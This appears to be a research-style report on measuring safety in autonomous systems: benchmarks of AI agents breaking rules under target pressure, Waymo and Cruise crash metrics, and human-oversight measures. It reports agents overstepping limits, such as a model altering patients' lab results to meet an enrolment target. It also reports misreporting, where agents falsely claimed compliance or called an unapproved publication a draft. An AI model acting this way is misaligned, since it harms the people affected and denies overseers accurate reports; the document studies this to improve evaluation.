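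Much of the variation between studies comes from what they count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had a perfect outcome score. One common violation was sending the user a message and operating a tool in the same step, which the instructions prohibited but which did not necessarily harm anyone. A violation rate of 83 per cent can be alarming or trivial depending on which rules were broken, so testers should publish the rate for each rule.

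In some tests, success already rules out most violations. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found that 95 to 99 per cent of successes on an airline benchmark broke no rule. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden change often makes the task fail. This supports the view that a better definition of the mission can catch known harms. But the same paper cites runs by another model in the same setting in which 17 of 98 successes broke a rule, and it found violations in 71 of 570 successes on a different benchmark.

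*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, also reports more favourable results. On tasks with at least one prohibition, agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2 per cent of 2,640 trials. Most failures on those tasks came from unfinished work.

Violations would be less informative if the tasks could not be completed within the rules. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) checked whether they could by giving eight models four attempts each at 648 tasks. On 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded without an unauthorised step, but the average rate of such successes was only 33.7 per cent. *OSGuard* (2026) took computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete and added hazards that left them solvable. The agent reached the goal every time, but did so unsafely on 37.8 per cent of runs.

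Asking for permission reduces violations but also lowers mission success. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of confirming actions with the user cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent for three models, while success fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A test that recorded only success would have shown the drop but missed the reduction in unauthorised changes.

### When the target and the rule conflict

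Supply vehicles and office agents often work under pressure to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated jobs in which an agent could reach its target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. The records contained 55 patients, but 25 had a laboratory result just above the trial's limit. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, decided without evidence that those 25 results were data-entry errors and replaced them with lower numbers. A mission metric that counted only invitations would have recorded a success.

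Each job came in two versions, one that required the agent to reach the target and one that only described the target as important. Four AI models scored the severity of any violation from 0 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted a median score of 3 or more as misconduct. They excluded each model's scores for its own runs.

The current version of the study covers 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no misconduct in 80 runs, while the rate was 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5, 43.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Because the study used only 40 jobs, Claude's result is still compatible with misconduct on up to about 9 per cent of similar jobs.

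The softer wording did not prevent misconduct. Across all the models, misconduct occurred in both versions of a job in 109 cases, only when the agent had to reach the target in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30. Newer models were not reliably better. Among nine pairs of an older and a newer model from the same product family, the misconduct rate fell in five and rose in four, including a rise from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

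Little of this misconduct is due to ignorance of the rules. When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own runs, Grok 4.20 recognised 46 of its 49 cases of misconduct as unethical. Testing whether a model knows the rules therefore cannot replace measuring how often it breaks them.

The overall rate of misbehaviour also depends heavily on which jobs the testers include. Two jobs involved nearly the same statistical checks, but the models misbehaved on 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article and 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant application. Li and colleagues warn against using the overall rate to predict how often incidents will occur in practice. No human checked the judges' scores.

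*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters where an agent encounters a rule. It uses seven simulated organisations with staff, documents and office tools, and 97 scenarios in which the agent cannot finish the task without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures when only one person has signed and nobody else is available. The agent should do what the rules allow, then stop and report.

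In one version, the user stated the rule in the instructions. In another, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task referred to. The researchers ran each version with and without pressure to persist, which consisted of instructions to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. Software scored the runs by checking whether the agent had changed something the rule protected. The table gives the average violation rates for 12 open models.

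| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to persist | Pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents were under pressure, 98.3 per cent of their violations of rules in documents came after the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Violation rates for these rules under pressure ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, so persistence does not inevitably lead to violations.

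A supply vehicle that relies on a language model could have the same weakness if its operator stated the deadline but the rule about pavements was in a separate manual. Testers should put rules where the system will find them in real use, because repeating them in the test instructions could make the system look much safer than it is.

Completion under policy would be useless in these scenarios because no agent could score above zero. An agent that stopped correctly would get the same score as one that forged a signature. The violation rate separates the two, but it can also make a weak system look better than it is. One model, gpt-oss-20b, often used none of the work tools, so it avoided some violations only because it failed to do the job.

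Agents' own reports were a poor substitute for logs. In 12 of 20 sampled violations that occurred only under pressure, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied. gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then described the update as a draft awaiting approval.

Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they made the models persist by instructing them rather than training them. But they cite OpenAI's August 2026 report on a real incident, in which agents trained to persist rarely gave up and increasingly used prohibited methods on tasks they could not solve.

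### Can a list catch harms that nobody listed?

A list of prohibited actions cannot capture all the harm that a mission score ignores. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on long computer tasks, describes an agent that used up all of a computer's storage to keep a task moving. Rules about which files it could delete or whom it could email would not have covered this.

A list of permitted actions works better, because any action not on it counts as a violation. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, an agent that answers a customer's email and also comments on a linked internal ticket commits a violation, even though nobody thought to prohibit the comment. The drawback is that people disagree about harmless extra actions. Three reviewers judged a sample of changes without seeing the software's scores. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and their majority view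 matched the software's score on 72 of those, but they were divided on others. If only changes visible outside the organisation counted, the overall violation rate would fall from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent.

Permitted lists suit office software because every change is recorded in a database. A vehicle constantly changes its surroundings by making noise, splashing puddles and holding up traffic, and nobody could authorise each effect in advance. It can also do unexpected harm through a permitted action. For example, if the list allows the vehicle to wait at the roadside, it could wait in front of the ambulance station without violating the list.

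*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that established methods require testers to set bounds on the range of possible behaviour, so that a sample can represent the whole. Agents make that range harder to bound because they choose their own sources and tools and carry memories from one task to the next. The paper concludes that testers can still support narrower claims, for instance about a mission with defined limits and constraints that software enforces while the agent is running. For the supply vehicle, that might mean approving it for two surveyed roads in daylight instead of for deliveries in general.

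Testers can also estimate how incomplete their list is. Suppose they read the logs of a random sample of runs, whether or not the runs broke a listed rule, and find 40 harmful incidents, including 4 types of harm that occur only once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then about 4 in 40, or 10 per cent, according to a standard statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. If that figure stays high as they read more logs, the list is still too incomplete to base a pass mark on.

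The estimate holds only for the conditions the testers sampled and the harms reviewers can see in a log. If a vehicle records only the road ahead, its log would not show an ambulance waiting behind it. Testers therefore need observers along the route and a way for villagers to report problems, and they should add any new harms they find to the list before the next round of tests.

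## What have driverless cars shown about safety metrics?

Driverless cars have produced more operating data than any other autonomous system. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads without a human driver, according to the company's safety data page. Engineers and regulators have tried several ways to score safety from such driving, and each misses some kinds of bad decision.

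### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated driving switches off or its human safety driver takes over. California began requiring companies to report disengagements in the 2010s, and people soon ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

Miles per disengagement depends on the safety drivers as well as the software. Suppose two companies each test the same software for 10,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 20 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 4 times. The first company scores 500 miles per disengagement and the second 2,500, although the second took more risk. A company can also raise the figure by testing on wide, empty roads.

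Engineers learn more by replaying each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done next. If 3 of the takeovers at each company would otherwise have ended in a collision, both programmes get the same result. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's predictions of how other road users would have reacted.

Once the safety driver leaves the car, nobody on board can take over, so disengagements can no longer serve as a measure. A driverless car can request advice from remote staff, but such a request is not a disengagement, and the car may not make one when its software assigns high confidence to a wrong choice.

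### Crashes per million miles

A crash rate can cover cars with or without a safety driver. To judge whether the rate is low, researchers compare it with a benchmark, usually the rate for human drivers in the same places:

reduction = 1 − (fleet's crashes per million miles / benchmark crashes per million miles)

Waymo's own researchers publish such a comparison and update it regularly, using methods from their peer-reviewed papers. Up to June 2026, the cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent below the benchmark of 3.77. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 per cent below the benchmark. Crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95 per cent below it, with about 3 crashes compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

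The reduction varies by crash type. The table shows the main types of injury crash, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
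| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that police records miss 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the airbag and serious-injury figures for unreported crashes.

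Crash rates must also be in the same unit to be compared. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashes instead would make the robotaxis' crash rate look almost twice as high relative to the national rate.

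### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. At the time, companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they considered.

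Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. This is good evidence for the company's central claim, though the researchers' judgements were subjective and the mileage data came from Waymo. No other robotaxi company published enough mileage data for a comparison.

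Results based on only a few crashes were much less certain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but there were only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher, based on three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60 per cent below the human rate to more than three times as high.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares driverless cars with human drivers by the share of their crashes that falls into each type, which requires no mileage data. This method can't show whether automated cars crash less often, but it can cover every company that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as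 often as they hit another vehicle. Among human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

A car's own decisions might still contribute to its being hit from behind, for instance if it brakes unexpectedly. Jang acknowledges this but finds no sign of it in the data. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, although the sample was too small to rule out equal rates.

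Jang also shows that towing can be a misleading measure of crash severity. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle had to be towed, but robotaxi companies collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In the federal reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. If every tow counts, reversing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Counting only tows of the other vehicle leaves no serious reversing crashes.

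Driverless cars may have lower injury rates partly because they often carry no one. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, while about half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. In Jang's sample, someone was injured in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the first figure to 44 per cent, which narrows the gap by about 42 per cent. Empty seats can explain only part of Waymo's lower injury rate, however, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by just as much.

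Another criticism is that the benchmark, the human average, includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline but warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo agrees that its comparison does not establish what is safe enough.

### Near misses and safe distances

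Crashes are rare, so engineers also measure how close cars come to crashing. One common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 10 metres behind one travelling at 15, the time to collision is 2 seconds. A tester might record a near miss whenever this time falls below 1.5 seconds.

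Time to collision can miss danger because it assumes that both cars keep a constant speed. If two cars travel at 20 metres per second with 5 metres between them, the gap is not shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes hard, the rear car will hit it.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, handles this case. It asks how large the gap must be for the rear car to stop in time if the front car brakes as hard as it can:

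minimum gap = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is travelling at 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is about 43 metres.

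A tester can use the rule as a decision metric by recording how often the car creates a gap that is too small, and whether it brakes properly when another driver creates one by cutting in. If everyone follows the rules and the assumed values hold, the car will never cause a collision. But assuming that the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 cuts the minimum gap from 43 metres to 14. A company could therefore improve its record by assuming better brakes, so any published score has to include the assumptions.

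Distance measures work less well for people the car cannot yet see. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after she ran into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 miles (27 kilometres) per hour to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her. Waymo's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

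That comparison covers only the braking, and time to collision likewise starts when the child comes into view. Neither measures the earlier decision about how fast to drive past a school with children nearby. A car travelling at 10 miles per hour needs about a third of the braking distance of one at 17. RSS has a rule about caution where visibility is limited, but engineers applying it must assume how fast a hidden person might emerge. NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit, and Waymo's response after the impact.

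### The stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly made a dangerous decision that did not appear in the crash figures. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some of the cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it while children were getting on or off.

Waymo explained the cause to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of the way. Such a car could have passed a test of whether it detected the bus, or even of whether it stopped.

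NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter describing one case in which the student was "still in the road".

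None of these passes caused a collision, so they added nothing to the crash rate. Even one injury crash would have raised the rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by only about half a per cent, because that rate corresponds to about 182 crashes. If the person injured had been a pedestrian, the reduction in pedestrian injuries would have fallen from 93 to 91 per cent.

The large mileage total also gave little reassurance about the new software. Waymo's comparison combines all its driverless miles, although the cars drove most of the early ones with older versions. Before the NTSB had reported on the case, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new, the safe miles came from different software and had failed to predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

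Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus. This pass had a different cause from the one the software update had fixed.

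In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo is confident that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief mentions that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so raw totals don't show which are safer. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

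As with the supply vehicle and cyclists, the useful figure would be a rate per encounter with a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one. A fair comparison would need the same number for human drivers. Austin's bus cameras capture vehicles that fail to stop, so someone would also have to count those that did stop.

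A reader replied to Koopman that cars that are much safer overall might be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare situations. That is a reasonable argument for keeping robotaxis, but it doesn't show that the public had to accept this particular risk to get the benefit. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were using the buses, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

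Freeway construction zones were another such case. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from its cars driving in closed freeway lanes. Waymo's published crash comparison with human drivers would not have covered this driving anyway, because the benchmark includes only surface streets.

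### Cruise and the second decision

A crash count can also miss a bad decision when there is a crash. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and ran over her with one wheel. It stopped less than two seconds after the impact, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles (12 kilometres) per hour.

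*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it began a standard manoeuvre to pull over to the kerb, which was meant to reduce the risk of another crash. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The car stopped early only because her body was causing a wheel to slip. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

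A crash-rate table would count one crash whether the car stayed where it was or drove on. It would usually also record the worst injury in the sequence, so if the first impacts had already caused a serious injury, dragging the woman would not have changed the entry. The decision to move needs its own score, based on whether the car had located her before it moved.

The robotaxi had also made questionable decisions before the collision. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles (9 to 22 kilometres) per hour because it predicted she would be gone when it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software then calculated paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the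 other car hit her, the robotaxi lost track of her. When she entered its lane, immediate braking could still have avoided the impact, but the robotaxi braked about half a second too late.

Cruise's staff called it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an accident. That may be fair for the first impact, which another driver caused, but it is a weaker defence of the pull-over, because the car could have stayed still without knowing exactly what had happened. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for them to confirm that it was safe to move.

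The case also showed that the company reports behind crash metrics can omit important facts. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so anyone who judged the crash from them would have missed the car's worst decision. Both outside studies of crash data rely partly on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang tested a language model on 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party. From the descriptions alone, the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7.

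### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, provides a way to catch such decisions earlier. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to one of those claims. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer supported and the developer has to find out why. Koopman was a principal author of the standard, so he has a stake in the method.

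Crashes can serve as indicators, but more useful indicators warn of a problem before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 leaves the developer to choose most of the indicators and thresholds. The ones below are examples for the Waymo and Cruise cases.

| Claim in the safety case | Possible indicator | Relevant event |
|---|---|---|
| The car remains stopped for a school bus until its signals end | Improper passes per 10,000 encounters | Passes increased after Waymo's August 2025 release |
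| Remote assistants give correct answers | Wrong answers per 1,000 requests | An assistant said that a school bus had no active signals |
| The car keeps track of people close to it | Nearby pedestrians lost from tracking, per 1,000 miles | Cruise's software lost the pedestrian before impact |
| After a collision, the car stays still until it is safe to move | Movements after contact without confirmation | The Cruise car moved about a twentieth of a second after stopping |

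The first indicator could have given a warning within weeks. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they meet 3,000 stopped buses a week, and the safety case includes a claim that they make at most one improper pass per 10,000 encounters. At that rate, Waymo should expect about one improper pass every three weeks. Three or more in a single week would happen by chance less than once in 250 weeks, so that would be strong evidence that the claim had become false.

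Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in the rate of passes. A decision metric therefore revealed a problem that the crash rate had not. But Waymo did not begin installing the fix until 5 November, and the cars kept driving on school days until then. As with the Patriot's misclassifications, the evidence was of limited use without a rule about who had to act on it. An indicator for school buses could come with a commitment to keep the cars away from them whenever the rate of passes exceeds a threshold, until it falls back below.

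Cruise's testers could have counted how often its software lost track of a nearby person, which can happen in ordinary traffic, without having to imagine a pedestrian thrown from one car into the path of another. A similar count might have exposed the way the software in the Tempe crash discarded its tracking history. Cruise's minor collisions also offered evidence about what its cars did after contact. Teoh and colleagues' sample includes 141 crashes involving Cruise cars, most of them too minor to report to the police. For each crash before October 2023, a reviewer could have checked whether the car moved before anyone had confirmed that moving was safe. It is less certain that Cruise would have set a strict enough threshold, since its engineers had designed the car to pull over without asking.

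Both companies' cars made their worst choices when avoiding obstruction. Waymo's cars left the school buses to avoid blocking them, and Cruise's car pulled over to clear its lane. Obstruction is also a harm. San Francisco had criticised Cruise for cars that blocked streets and emergency crews, and Lung and Carlson (2026) mention in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked traffic there during a power cut in December 2025. A developer who tracks only one of obstruction and unsafe movement will tend to build cars that do more of the other. The safety case needs an indicator for each, and a rule for which takes priority when a person may be under the car or a child may be crossing in front of a bus.

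Outsiders rarely see these indicators. NHTSA had to ask Waymo which metrics it used to assess its cars' behaviour around school buses, and for the values of those metrics. Much of the public evidence about that behaviour came from Austin because school buses there carry cameras.

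## How is the human's part measured?

When a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026, its software had sent the right question to a remote human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Testing the software alone would not have revealed that weakness. The supply vehicle also has an operator, so its results depend on how well the operator does the job.

A more reliable AI can lead to worse decisions once its human operator is taken into account. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI that is 95 per cent reliable with one that is 90 per cent reliable but whose errors are easier for people to correct. Suppose the 95 per cent AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and its operator corrects 10 of them, which leaves 960 good decisions. The 90 per cent AI makes 100 mistakes, but its operator corrects 70,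 which leaves 970. If that operator also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the AI's 900 correct decisions, however, the total falls to 952, and the 95 per cent AI is ahead again.

According to Helmer and colleagues, many systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check effectively whether the person will do so. They often ignore the possibility that the person will overrule the machine when it is right.

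### Approving, supervising or absent

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomy describes three levels of human involvement and recommends different tests for each. A system may use all three during one mission.

| Level | Example from the supply vehicle | What testers should focus on |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: a person approves or rejects each recommendation | The vehicle asks permission to pull out round the van | Whether the display lets the person make an informed decision |
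| On the loop: a person monitors and steps in when necessary | The vehicle pulls out unless the operator stops it | Whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively |
| Out of the loop: nobody oversees the system | The vehicle decides alone after losing its radio link | Whether the system is reliable and accurate and stays within its orders |

Testers also have to check changes between levels, and what happens if the system needs a person to step in and nobody does.

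Human supervisors are a safeguard only if they notice bad decisions and can stop them in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists three conditions: the error must be detectable, the supervisor must be able to identify it, and the available interventions must work. Suppose the supervisor's screen shows 90 per cent of a vehicle's dangerous decisions. The supervisor recognises 60 per cent of those shown, and stops the vehicle in time for 70 per cent of those recognised. The supervisor then stops the vehicle in time for only about 38 per cent of all its dangerous decisions.

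Response time is the easiest part of the human's role to measure. Testers record how long the operator takes to act after a hazard appears or an alarm sounds, and compare each time with the deadline. An average can hide failures. If five operators take 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 7 seconds, the mean is 3 seconds, but one misses a 4-second deadline. Sometimes the deadline is too short for anyone to meet, as when the Uber car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the guidebook, a person may also provide no real check in missile defence, because there may be too little time to do more than blindly trust the system or refuse to.

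The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires testers to evaluate how people and the system work together. Testers must assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected performance limits. They must also assess whether users have confidence in the system, and can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. The evaluation also covers usability, the instructions given to users and the effectiveness of the whole team. The manual gives no formulas for these, and its "response time" measures the system rather than the person, so testers have to take their measures from research on human performance.

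### Awareness and workload

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around a task. Its three parts are perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next.

A well-established way to measure situation awareness is to pause a simulated task without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. In the case of the stopped van, a tester might ask where the nearest pedestrian is (perception), why the van has stopped (comprehension) and what it will do in the next ten seconds (projection). The tester checks the answers against the simulator's records and calculates the percentage correct for each type of question. An operator who gets 90 per cent of the perception questions right but only 40 per cent of the projection questions notices most of what is happening but often fails to predict what the van will do next.

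The method has drawbacks. Testers cannot safely pause a real vehicle in traffic, and operators may learn from the questions what to watch for on the next run. The questions also test memory, so an operator who could have found the answer on the screen in a second may get it wrong. And an operator who understands the danger may still fail to act.

Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed, each on a scale from 0 to 100. If an operator's ratings are 80, 10, 70, 60, 50 and 30, in that order, the moderate average of 50 obscures the high mental demand and time pressure, so testers should report the separate ratings as well. A low score can be a bad sign, because an operator who has stopped checking the vehicle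 has little to do.

The guidebook warns that questionnaires alone are not enough to evaluate a human-machine team. People may not know how well they are supervising.

### Trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Testers can compare trust with reliability by asking operators how often they expect the vehicle to choose correctly, then checking its record. Suppose operators expect it to be right 90 per cent of the time, both by day and at night, but the true figures are 98 per cent by day and 82 per cent at night. Their trust is about right on average, but they trust the vehicle too little by day and too much at night.

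Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 papers, point out that workload, time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence affect reliance as well. An overworked operator might accept advice that she distrusts. Testers therefore need to measure reliance directly, with two rates:

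over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Suppose the vehicle advises an operator 200 times on whether the road ahead is safe to enter.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (160 times) | 144 | 16 |
| Advice is wrong (40 times) | 14 | 26 |

Over-reliance is 14/40, or 35 per cent, and under-reliance is 16/160, or 10 per cent. The operator's overall acceptance rate of 79 per cent shows neither problem. Testers need both the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, because an operator who accepted all the advice would have no under-reliance but 100 per cent over-reliance.

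The rates do not show whether the advice changed the operator's mind. An operator who accepted wrong advice may have already made the same mistake herself. In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again, which can show whether the advice changed their decision.

Suppose the operator's first decision was already wrong in 10 of the 14 cases of over-reliance. The advice then misled her in only 4 of the 30 cases where she began with the right answer and the advice was wrong. Teaching her to be more suspicious of the vehicle would do little about the 10 cases where her first decision was wrong, because there she needs to become better at judging roads.

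Published rates can differ simply because researchers divide by different totals. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with help from AI. The advice misled participants in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they were initially correct. If the operator's first decision was right in 150 of 200 cases, her rate by that definition would be 4/150, or about 3 per cent, instead of 35 per cent.

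Asking for a first decision may also make people perform better in tests than they would in service because, as Lai and colleagues note, it forces them to think more deliberately. The supply vehicle's operator normally just watches, so testers should also measure how she performs when nobody asks her for a first decision. The choice of participants matters too. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices, and found no consensus on which measures to use.

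### How many faults does a supervisor catch?

Testers can measure supervision directly by planting faults and counting how many the supervisor corrects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who each supervised an AI coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail on two, and had a silent fault that passed the checks on the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

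Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the supply vehicle's testers used only expert operators, they could therefore overestimate how well an ordinary crew would supervise it.

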